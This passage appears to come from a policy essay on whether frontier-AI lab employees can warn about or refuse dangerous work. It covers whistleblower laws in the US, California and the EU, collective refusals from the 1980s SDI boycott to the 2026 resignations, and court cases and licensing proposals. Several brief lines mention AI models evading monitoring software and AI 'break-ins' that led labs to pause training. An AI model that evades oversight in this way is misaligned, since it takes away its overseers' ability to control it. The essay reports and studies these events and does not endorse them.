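The bill has attracted support but made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. That month a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also included whistleblower protections. But in mid-September Saxena (2026)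 reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the whistleblower proposals by early December.

### California and Europe

California has gone further with SB 53, a frontier AI law that has protected some employees since January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable models from using contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. This grants part of what the signers wanted, but the company still runs the process.

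SB 53 is narrower than the federal bill. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else but notices a flaw may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

The law also requires the danger to be catastrophic, meaning that it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer in the Hugging Face example might struggle to show that the model could do that much harm. But employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to isolate models during tests, the engineer could report that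 it had broken the promise.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants. Its protections were due to extend to reports about the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach.

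| Law | People it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rules | Anyone with information, including outsiders; employees for retaliation claims | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Fines for silencing people; reinstatement and double back pay for an employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Present and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
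| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Protection from retaliation and compensation under national law |

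The EU directive comes closest to granting the signers' last request. It protects people who go to the public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. The federal bill and SB 53 do not expressly protect someone who goes to a journalist. But European law would probably do little for a researcher in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed them for reporting to EU authorities.

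DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. British law sets much stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling the employer. These laws mainly protect people who report problems, so an engineer dismissed for refusing to do the work may need to rely on a different law.

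### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A public description of how a model evaded its monitoring software could help someone else make a model do the same. Details of a security flaw could help thieves, and competitors would like to know what a lab's next model can do. An employee who sees only part of a project may also misjudge the danger, and the company can't take the information back once it is public.

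William Saunders, a signer who had left OpenAI, answered part of this concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. A company can protect its trade secrets without forbidding staff to say that managers ignored a warning.

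This distinction works well for most complaints about how a company handled a risk, but less well for test results, which may be the best evidence of danger and also reveal details of an unreleased product. It is safer to let employees report these results to a regulator in confidence, as the federal bill would. That would also address the security concern, if the agency can keep the results confidential and has staff who understand them.

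Trade-secret law gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company might argue that it doesn't protect an employee who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to the reports that the bill covers.

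### Who has used these protections?

The clearest test so far is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders. He alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI was failing to prioritise safety in its chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leadership. Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, and the court does not appear to have ruled on his claims.

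Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he is relying on older California law. He therefore connects the dangers he saw with illegal conduct, alleging in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An employee who feared that people would lose control of a model might find it harder to name a law the company was about to break.

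A ruling for Kim could confirm that California protects employees who raise safety concerns inside their company, even if they don't go to a regulator or the press, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary of the case. That would help lab staff, most of whom will probably tell a manager first.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Since most American employees work at will, colleagues who saw the dismissal might decide to keep quiet even if OpenAI's account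 is true.

No court appears to have decided a retaliation case under SB 53. That is only weak evidence that employees aren't using the law, because a successful anonymous report may never become public. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027.

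## Why do signatures so rarely become refusals?

Whistleblower laws help employees report a danger, but the company still decides what to do about it. Employees who want to change that decision may have to withhold their work. OpenAI's staff threatened to do this in November 2023 and got what they wanted within days.

### A threat that worked

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, said that otherwise there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Two days later, Altman announced he would return under a new board.

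Leaving a frontier lab had rarely carried so little financial risk. According to Personnel Today, the signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Fortune (2023) reported that the head of Salesforce, a large software company, offered to match the full pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees on US visas. Staying had become expensive. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that a venture capital firm helped draft the letter.

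The threat may have been partly a bluff. The signers stated only that they "may choose to resign". Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressed to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, also described pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter issue from the following year, that many of those who had not signed were gone six months later. But the directors could not tell who was bluffing, and testing the threat would have been reckless with 97% of the staff on the list.

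So lab employees can overturn a decision by the people formally in charge. It is much less clear that they would do so for an ethical rule. OpenAI's staff were defending a popular leader and the value of their own shares. They accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the company's mission, but did not appeal to any oath or code. Engineers who wanted their lab to slow down could expect no help from investors or executives, and if they succeeded, their colleagues' shares would probably lose value.

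### The physicists who refused

A pledge by American physicists in the 1980s is a better comparison, because it was about the work itself. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". Its managers soon offered research grants to universities. In 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began collecting signatures from colleagues who thought the plan dangerous, as Physics Today reported that summer. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, helped lead the campaign.

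The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the text preserved by the American Physical Society. The promise was clear, since anyone could tell whether a professor had taken the money. More than 7,000 American scientists and engineers eventually signed, including 57% of the faculty in the twenty highest-rated physics departments, according to the magazine Science for the People.

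In the 1985 news report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, one of the organisers admitted that refusing the money would probably hurt the researchers who did so. Donald Hicks, a Defense Department official, told senators that he did not much want the department's money going to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. Some scientists still did more than the pledge asked. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, left optical computing after twenty years because of the military's interest in it, and concentrated on medical imaging.

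But most signers kept their jobs and could apply for grants elsewhere. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had less freedom. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained that they had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge "might be tantamount to promising to resign". Their organisers instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research, and more than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories signed it. These scientists shared many of the professors' objections, but they were not asked to refuse the work, which would have meant defying their employers. A researcher at a frontier lab is in much the same position.

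The professors' refusal did not stop the programme. Its funding rose from $1.62 billion in the 1985 financial year to $3.53 billion in 1987, according to Physics Today's *SDI*, although Congress cut the administration's request by $901 million in 1986 and by almost $2 billion the next year. The boycott probably contributed to these cuts by giving critics in Congress a long list of distinguished doubters. Other causes included technical failures, budget pressure and arms talks with the Soviet Union. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he could not separate the boycott's influence from that of the other causes.

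Programme officials gave conflicting accounts of the campaign's effect. In 1986 the programme's director, James Abrahamson, conceded that it was "having a lot of impact", but a spokesman said the next year that there had been "absolutely no impact". James Ionson, who ran the office that gave universities grants, said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. That was partly bravado, but another official noted that very little of the work was basic research, so the programme did not depend heavily on professors. Their signatures did more to influence politicians than to deprive the programme of researchers.

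### Why refusals stall

Employees who object to a project may each be waiting for others to refuse first. Suppose ten researchers at one lab all think a project is wrong. One will refuse to work on it even if nobody else does, but the others will refuse only after 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 colleagues, respectively, have done so.

The first researcher refuses, which is enough for the second to refuse, and those two are enough for the third. The fourth joins once three have refused. The refusals stop at four because the next two researchers each need five others to refuse first. If one of those two had needed only four, all ten would have refused. The manager sees four refusals, gives the work to the other six, and may never learn that they also object.

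Now suppose the researchers sign a conditional pledge, which takes effect only once a set number of people have signed. If that number is ten, every signer knows that nine colleagues will refuse with them. That is enough for even the most cautious, so all ten can sign and then refuse. If only seven sign, none of them has to refuse.

A lower trigger would be safer, because a single holdout can block a pledge that needs all ten researchers to sign. If six signatures were enough, the six most willing researchers could sign, each sure that five others would join. Their refusal would then bring in the remaining four one after another.

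Holding people to the pledge afterwards is harder. Suppose the employer wins back one of the two researchers who each needed five colleagues to refuse, perhaps with a retention bonus of the kind Turner imagined. The researcher who needed nine now has only eight colleagues refusing and returns to work. That leaves the one who needed eight with seven, so they return too, and so on until only the original four remain. The group can prevent this only if its members keep their promise after someone else has broken it. A conditional pledge therefore solves the problem of who goes first, but its members still need an internalised norm of keeping their word.

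### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026 a post on an online forum proposed such a pledge for frontier labs, partly inspired by the biologists who had given up work on mirror life. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the labs promised the same. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post did not specify how many months the pause would last or how many signers it would need.

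The plan was to first survey researchers about what would persuade them to join. If the answers were encouraging, a website would show how many people had signed at each lab, with the labs' names hidden, so that signers could see the trigger approaching and make arrangements. The published totals might influence governments even if the pledge never took effect, because a promise to stop work is stronger evidence of alarm than a letter. A very low total would suggest that the public should not rely on researchers to restrain the industry.

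The first difficulty is verification. The organisers would need to confirm that each signer worked at a frontier lab, but the proposal's author saw no risk-free way to check a work email address. If the names leaked, an employer could pressure the signers or dismiss them before the pledge took effect. Without checks, anybody could add fake signatures, and researchers might give up their pay believing that more colleagues had joined them than really had.

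The required numbers are hard to reach because signers who walk out for months could lose their jobs, their unvested shares and, for some foreign researchers, the right to stay in the country. In discussions of a similar plan, someone suggested that non-profits could hire the researchers who needed visas, because the annual limit on H-1B visas does not apply to such employers. This resembles the fund for "refugee" scientists that Albery described decades earlier. But the jobs would have to be real, and few non-profits could suddenly create dozens of them.

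Rival labs are perhaps the most serious obstacle. The author wanted researchers at Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek to take part, as well as those at the three leading labs. One reader estimated that the labs least likely to cooperate were only two to five months behind the leaders. If so, a three-month halt at the leading labs might erase most of their lead, and a year-long halt would achieve little unless the other labs joined. Chinese researchers who took part might face punishment from their government as well as their employer.

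The author asked for someone else to run the project, and no such pledge appears to have opened for signature.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months later, in July, lab employees did act together in large numbers, but on an open letter that was much easier to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results.

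The signers included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 within a day, and Willison gave it as 1,324 in early August. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may value their privacy, but the number is striking because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

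In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called the open letter the most important in years and said that it increased his hope of humanity's survival. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, supported it a week later and called for mandatory rules on AI (Gottheimer 2026, *STATEMENT*). A government that wanted to slow AI down could now point out that many of the industry's leaders had asked for the means to do it.

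The letter does not commit its signers to anything, however, and as Stan noted, it does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The reason it gives is that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

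The companies are therefore waiting for one another, much as the ten researchers were. The employees could have tried to break the deadlock themselves by turning the letter into a conditional pledge, adding a promise to stop work if enough people at every lab did the same. Nobody knows how many of the 1,324 would have signed that version, but without Amodei's example and their employers' approval, the number would surely have been much smaller.

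Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated break-ins by their models, partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. But on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The signers had made no promises, so this did not break one.

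### The resignations of 2026

Some people did leave. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a series of posts, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

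Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so his refusal probably cost him a great deal of money. He made his reasons clear. By contrast, when Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, his farewell letter was so vague that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* could say only that he was deeply concerned about "something".

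People more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The size of the audience was new. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI.

Coxon's colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon but then set out plans for Anthropic to keep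 developing its models.

Ignorance of the danger does not explain why so few people refuse. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all stayed while saying publicly that the risk was grave. Coxon had also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but no mass departure followed.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doubted that governments would find the will to slow AI while outsiders could not see what was happening inside the labs, so he was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He also warned that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. His reasons were similar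 to Coxon's, but his departure is weaker evidence of a costly refusal because he went straight to a job where he could continue his safety work and does not mention losing any shares.

### Should a worried researcher leave or stay?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, appealed to researchers at the labs in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He argued that the companies' safety research was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. As an alternative, he offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just obtained more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments and was looking for staff. Bengio was therefore recruiting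 as well as giving moral advice, though the funding also made his advice easier to follow.

The case for staying is strong. Benton, who left, said many of his former colleagues feel trapped because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". A lab that loses its most careful researchers will probably still train its next model, but with fewer people to look for dangerous behaviour, argue for a delay or notice that a safety test is too easy. Researchers outside the labs usually can't examine an unreleased model, and Bengio himself accepts that staff have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public.

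Researchers also lose their bargaining power when they resign. They can threaten to resign many times, but once they have left, the employer has no reason to negotiate with them. Resignations can make a later group refusal impossible. In the invented example, suppose the four most willing researchers resign one at a time and their colleagues stop counting them. No conditional pledge could then get all six remaining researchers to refuse, because each could count on at most five others, and four of them need more than five.

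People who stay can also make a departure more powerful. Much of the force of Coxon's warning came from Hubinger and Marks, who confirmed parts of it while still working at Anthropic. If they had left years earlier, the company could have dismissed all three as outsiders.

But one weakness of the argument about less careful replacements is that employees at every lab can use it about every other lab. Anthropic's staff can say that they must stay ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff can say the same about Meta or a Chinese company. They cannot all be the most responsible, and they all help speed up the race that each of them fears. Bengio rejects the argument on similar grounds, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build this technology safely.

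The case for staying also depends on a person's work. An engineer who builds monitoring software has a good reason to stay, since refusing that work could make a model more dangerous. That reason is weaker for someone in Coxon's old job, whose main contribution is a more capable model. A pretraining researcher who stays to influence the company should be able to name something that has changed because they stayed.

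Finally, the case for staying can become an excuse that nothing would overturn. Coxon told TIME that his colleagues had "accepted that the whole race is happening", and that they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Researchers could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave and showing it to people they trust. A company that met those conditions might still lose only one employee at a time, but employees could not change their conditions without the people they had told knowing.

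### Will refusals still matter when AI does the research?

In 2023 Microsoft was willing to hire all of OpenAI's staff because people who could build frontier models were scarce. That scarcity may not last. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the automation of AI research could be close. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI engineer, wrote in a comment on the letter that AI was already "performing superhuman feats of software engineering". Zhao thought the labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

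If they are right, most engineers are losing the power to delay a project by refusing to work on it. In 2018 Google's Group of Nine could delay a security feature by declining to build it, but a manager who can give the same task to a model doesn't need engineers to agree. Progress may also depend more on computing power than on researchers' ideas in the future, in which case a lab could keep training models during a long walkout.

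A few people might become more important for a while, because someone has to choose which experiments the AI systems run, check the results and approve the next large training run. A company might find these people as hard to replace as Turner thought Google's top researchers were. But a small group is easier to pay off than a large one, and its members are likely to be senior employees with the most valuable shares.

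Employees' knowledge will probably give them power for longer than their labour does. Benton pointed out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever learning of it. Even if a model can replace an engineer's labour, that engineer may still be one of the few people able to tell a regulator what happened. Coxon's resignation put pressure on Anthropic because the public believed he knew what he was talking about, and hardly at all because the company needed him to train its next model.

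No lab has faced a mass refusal since its models became as capable as they are now, so nobody has measured how much bargaining power the staff have left. That uncertainty makes waiting risky. Cautious researchers want clearer evidence of danger before they give up their jobs, but the clearest evidence may come from AI systems that can already do those jobs.

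## Would the law or a licence protect an engineer who refuses?

If a lab can give an engineer's work to a model or a colleague, an engineer who refuses an order can't rely on being hard to replace and needs some other protection. Whistleblower laws are of limited use to people who refuse to do the work. They have to rely mainly on the public-policy exception, a rule that American judges developed themselves. In many states, it lets even at-will employees sue if they were fired for a reason that violates public policy.

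An engineer fired for refusing to commit a crime has the easiest case. In 1980 California's highest court allowed a lawsuit by a man who said he had lost his job for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. Suing over a refusal based on a professional code is harder, because the employer may never have agreed to the code and no law may mention it.

### The BART engineers

Three engineers in California nearly got a ruling on this question in the 1970s. They worked for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco that was supposed to run its trains automatically. Stephen Unger tells their story in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. He is sympathetic to them, since he led the committee that persuaded the IEEE, the engineering society, to support them.

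Hjortsvang had been sending his managers critical memos since 1969. In one he predicted that faults in the control system would stop a train every three and a half hours. Blankenzee's managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". In late 1971 the three men took their concerns to a member of BART's board, who later told the press. The board backed the managers, who dismissed all three engineers in March 1972 without giving written reasons. That October the control system failed and a train overran a station, injuring several passengers.

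The engineers sued for $885,000. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief arguing that every engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who dismissed an engineer for keeping that promise would be breaking the contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reported to be $75,000, and the engineers accepted. They were short of money, and they had damaged their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind the approach to the board. Because they settled, no judge ruled on the IEEE's argument.

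The IEEE later voted to support two more members. Virginia Edgerton had lost her job after trying to correct a problem with New York's emergency call system, and Salvador Castro had lost his after finding a defect in an infant incubator. The society ended all such support in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. An undated IEEE page, *Ethics and Ethical Support*, lists the BART brief as the only one the society had filed. In all three cases the employer had fired the engineer before the society helped, as a campaigner pointed out in *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a document on the engineering history website ETHW, and a brief or an award does not replace lost wages during a lawsuit.

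### A doctor's oath in court

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a refusal based on the Hippocratic oath. Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team developing a liquid diarrhoea drug for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some people suspected of causing cancer. The team had agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months. Then, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

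Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic Oath as she understood it. He took her off the project, and she resigned, believing she was being demoted. The judges assumed in her favour that Ortho had in effect dismissed her over the dispute.

The judges also created the legal right she needed. They ruled that a New Jersey employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy", and that a professional code can sometimes contain such a mandate. But they decided that the oath contained no mandate that covered her case, and she lost without a trial.

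The majority thought a promise never to do harm was too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho could not test the drug on people without the Food and Drug Administration's approval, so Pierce could not have hurt anyone by continuing. She had also called saccharin controversial, not dangerous, and accepted that her supervisor had a right to his own reading of the oath. The judges feared "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

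That fear seems exaggerated, because Pierce was asking for damages for losing her job, and Ortho could have carried on without her. One judge, Morris Pashman, dissented. Several detailed codes of medical ethics, including the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's guidelines, restricted risky experiments on people, and he thought any of them might have supplied the clear mandate. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on them. An engineer who refuses an order would therefore be wise to name the exact rule the order breaks.

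In the earlier example, an engineer's lab sees a one-in-twenty chance that a new model could evade its monitoring software. Part of the reasoning against Pierce would not apply to that engineer, because no agency like the FDA has to approve a model before a lab trains or tests it. The break-ins of 2026 also showed that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. But the lab could still call the dispute a difference of professional opinion, and that argument would be as strong as it was in 1980.

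### An accountant's rules

An accountant had more success sixteen years later in the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). Diana Mariani said that her supervisor at a health insurer had told her to identify benefits of a planned merger or lose her job. She could not find any because the other two companies were insolvent. She also objected to several irregularities in the accounts. The insurer dismissed her in 1991 and called it a restructuring.

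Mariani relied on Rule 7.3 of Colorado's accountancy board, which forbids accountants to knowingly misrepresent facts or let others overrule their judgement. The insurer replied that ethical codes were too vague and variable to give employers fair warning. The judges disagreed, but they limited which rules an employee could rely on. A rule must be designed to serve the public rather than the profession, deal with more than technical or administrative matters, and clearly require or forbid specific conduct. A court must also weigh the public interest behind the rule against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

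The judges found that Rule 7.3 met the test and ordered a new trial. They also held that employees can refuse an order simply by not carrying it out, which would help an engineer who objects and then quietly leaves a task undone. Colorado courts were still following the decision ten years later.

A law about a licensed profession may still be too general to protect someone who refuses. In an earlier Colorado case, a hospital dismissed a nurse who feared for patients and refused to cut her staff's overtime. She cited a statute under which nurses could lose their licences for endangering patients, but the court ruled that it did not protect her.

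### Would the ACM code count?

| | Hippocratic Oath | Colorado accountants' Rule 7.3 | ACM code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | Medical tradition | A board created by state law | A private association |
| Relevant wording | Never do harm to anyone | Do not knowingly misrepresent facts | Treat the public good as paramount; reassess unpredictable systems or do not deploy them |
| Penalty for breaking it | None under the oath itself | Professional discipline | Expulsion at most |
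| View of the courts | Too general to protect Pierce | Clear enough to protect Mariani | Apparently untested |

The ACM code is clearly meant to serve the public, but most of it is too general to meet the Colorado test. An employer could reasonably say it didn't know what counted as "ethically justified" harm. The clause on unpredictable machine-learning systems is the most likely to meet the test. An engineer dismissed for refusing to deploy such a system when the lab had no plan to reassess it would have a respectable argument in New Jersey or Colorado. The argument would be weaker for an engineer who refused to train the system, because the clause does not cover training.

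Even the best clause lacks legal backing. The Colorado judges stressed that legislators had created the accountancy board and that its rules bound every certified accountant in the state. Many AI engineers have never joined the ACM, so a lab could argue that the ACM's code does not represent the profession.

The ACM code would help least in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. As the Colorado judges noted, California's highest court had ruled that only the constitution or a statute could supply the public policy. The court later accepted regulations issued under a statute, but the code is none of these. An engineer in San Francisco would do better to show that the order was illegal, for example because it broke a safety framework that SB 53 requires the lab to follow.

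### What medicine has that AI lacks

A licensing law could supply what the ACM code lacks, because a public board would issue the rules and punish people who broke them. Whether licensing would suit AI depends partly on how much AI development resembles medicine. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) identifies four important differences between the two.

Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders. The medical profession has also long debated what makes a good doctor, and it has revised its standards after scandals such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Mittelstadt found the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical by comparison.

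The third difference is that medicine has ways to turn principles into daily practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors can learn from earlier cases. AI developers mostly have to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires. The last difference is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's licence, but AI developers face few comparable penalties.

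Mittelstadt cites a review of earlier research in which codes had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. He suggests that licensing should start with the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also warns that a focus on individual ethics can distract people from companies whose whole business is harmful.

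A licence would directly address the lack of accountability, and a licensing board's decisions could gradually build up the practical guidance that AI lacks. Giving developers a common aim through a licence would be much harder.

### A code that binds the replacement too

The best argument for licensing is that it could stop a colleague from taking over work that an engineer refuses to do. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe a company whose developers find that its hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool might make it perform worse. Society would be better off if every developer refused to leave the tool as it was, but any one who refuses may be replaced. They call this a social dilemma because each individual has too much to lose by doing what would be best for everyone.

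Strümke and colleagues argue that developers of medium- and high-risk AI should need a licence, that national organisations should keep registers of them, and that they should all follow the same code. A manager would then have little reason to dismiss a developer for refusing unethical work, because any licensed replacement would have to refuse as well. Companies face a similar dilemma, since one that behaves ethically may lose out to competitors that do not. Strümke and colleagues think that solving the developers' problem would also solve the companies' problem, because no company could find people willing to do unethical work.

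A mandatory code would do what a conditional pledge is meant to do, without needing enough people to sign first. In the example of ten researchers who each waited for others to refuse, the code would require all ten to refuse at the same time. Anyone who returned to the work for a bonus would risk losing their licence.

But a shared code only works if people read it the same way. Pierce's supervisor was also a doctor, and he saw nothing in the oath that forbade the research. A vague code would leave AI engineers in her position, with licensed colleagues who sincerely disagreed and were ready to take over the work. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes might have less effect than they hope, that nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, and that large companies might seek influence by funding the organisations that write the codes.

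### How an AI licence would work

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes a more detailed licensing system, under which engineers would need a licence before they could build commercial AI products. A licensing board would first have to define who counts as an AI engineer. Applicants would need approved training, and AI degrees would have to include courses such as safety and ethics, which few degrees required when she wrote. US states usually license professions, but Sharma wants a single federal board because AI products cross state borders easily. Its members would include practitioners and lay people.

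Engineers would write the technical and ethical standards through professional organisations, with separate rules for different fields. The right way to test a medical tool, for instance, may be wrong for a military one. Sharma thinks engineers can update these rules faster than legislators can and are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board, which would investigate and could fine, suspend or expel an engineer. People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, meaning work that falls below the standards of competent members of the profession. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for reckless work.

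Large teams are a problem for any such system because everyone can blame someone else. Sharma draws on civil engineering to suggest that the person who gives final approval to an AI product should answer for everything from the data to the safety tests. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people, the main engineer argued that each person was responsible only for their own part of the design. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it.

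This may be the most useful part of her proposal for a frontier lab. If the law required a licensed person's approval before a lab could release a model, that person could delay the release even if AI had written all the code. The lab could look for a more compliant signer, but anyone who signed would risk their own career.

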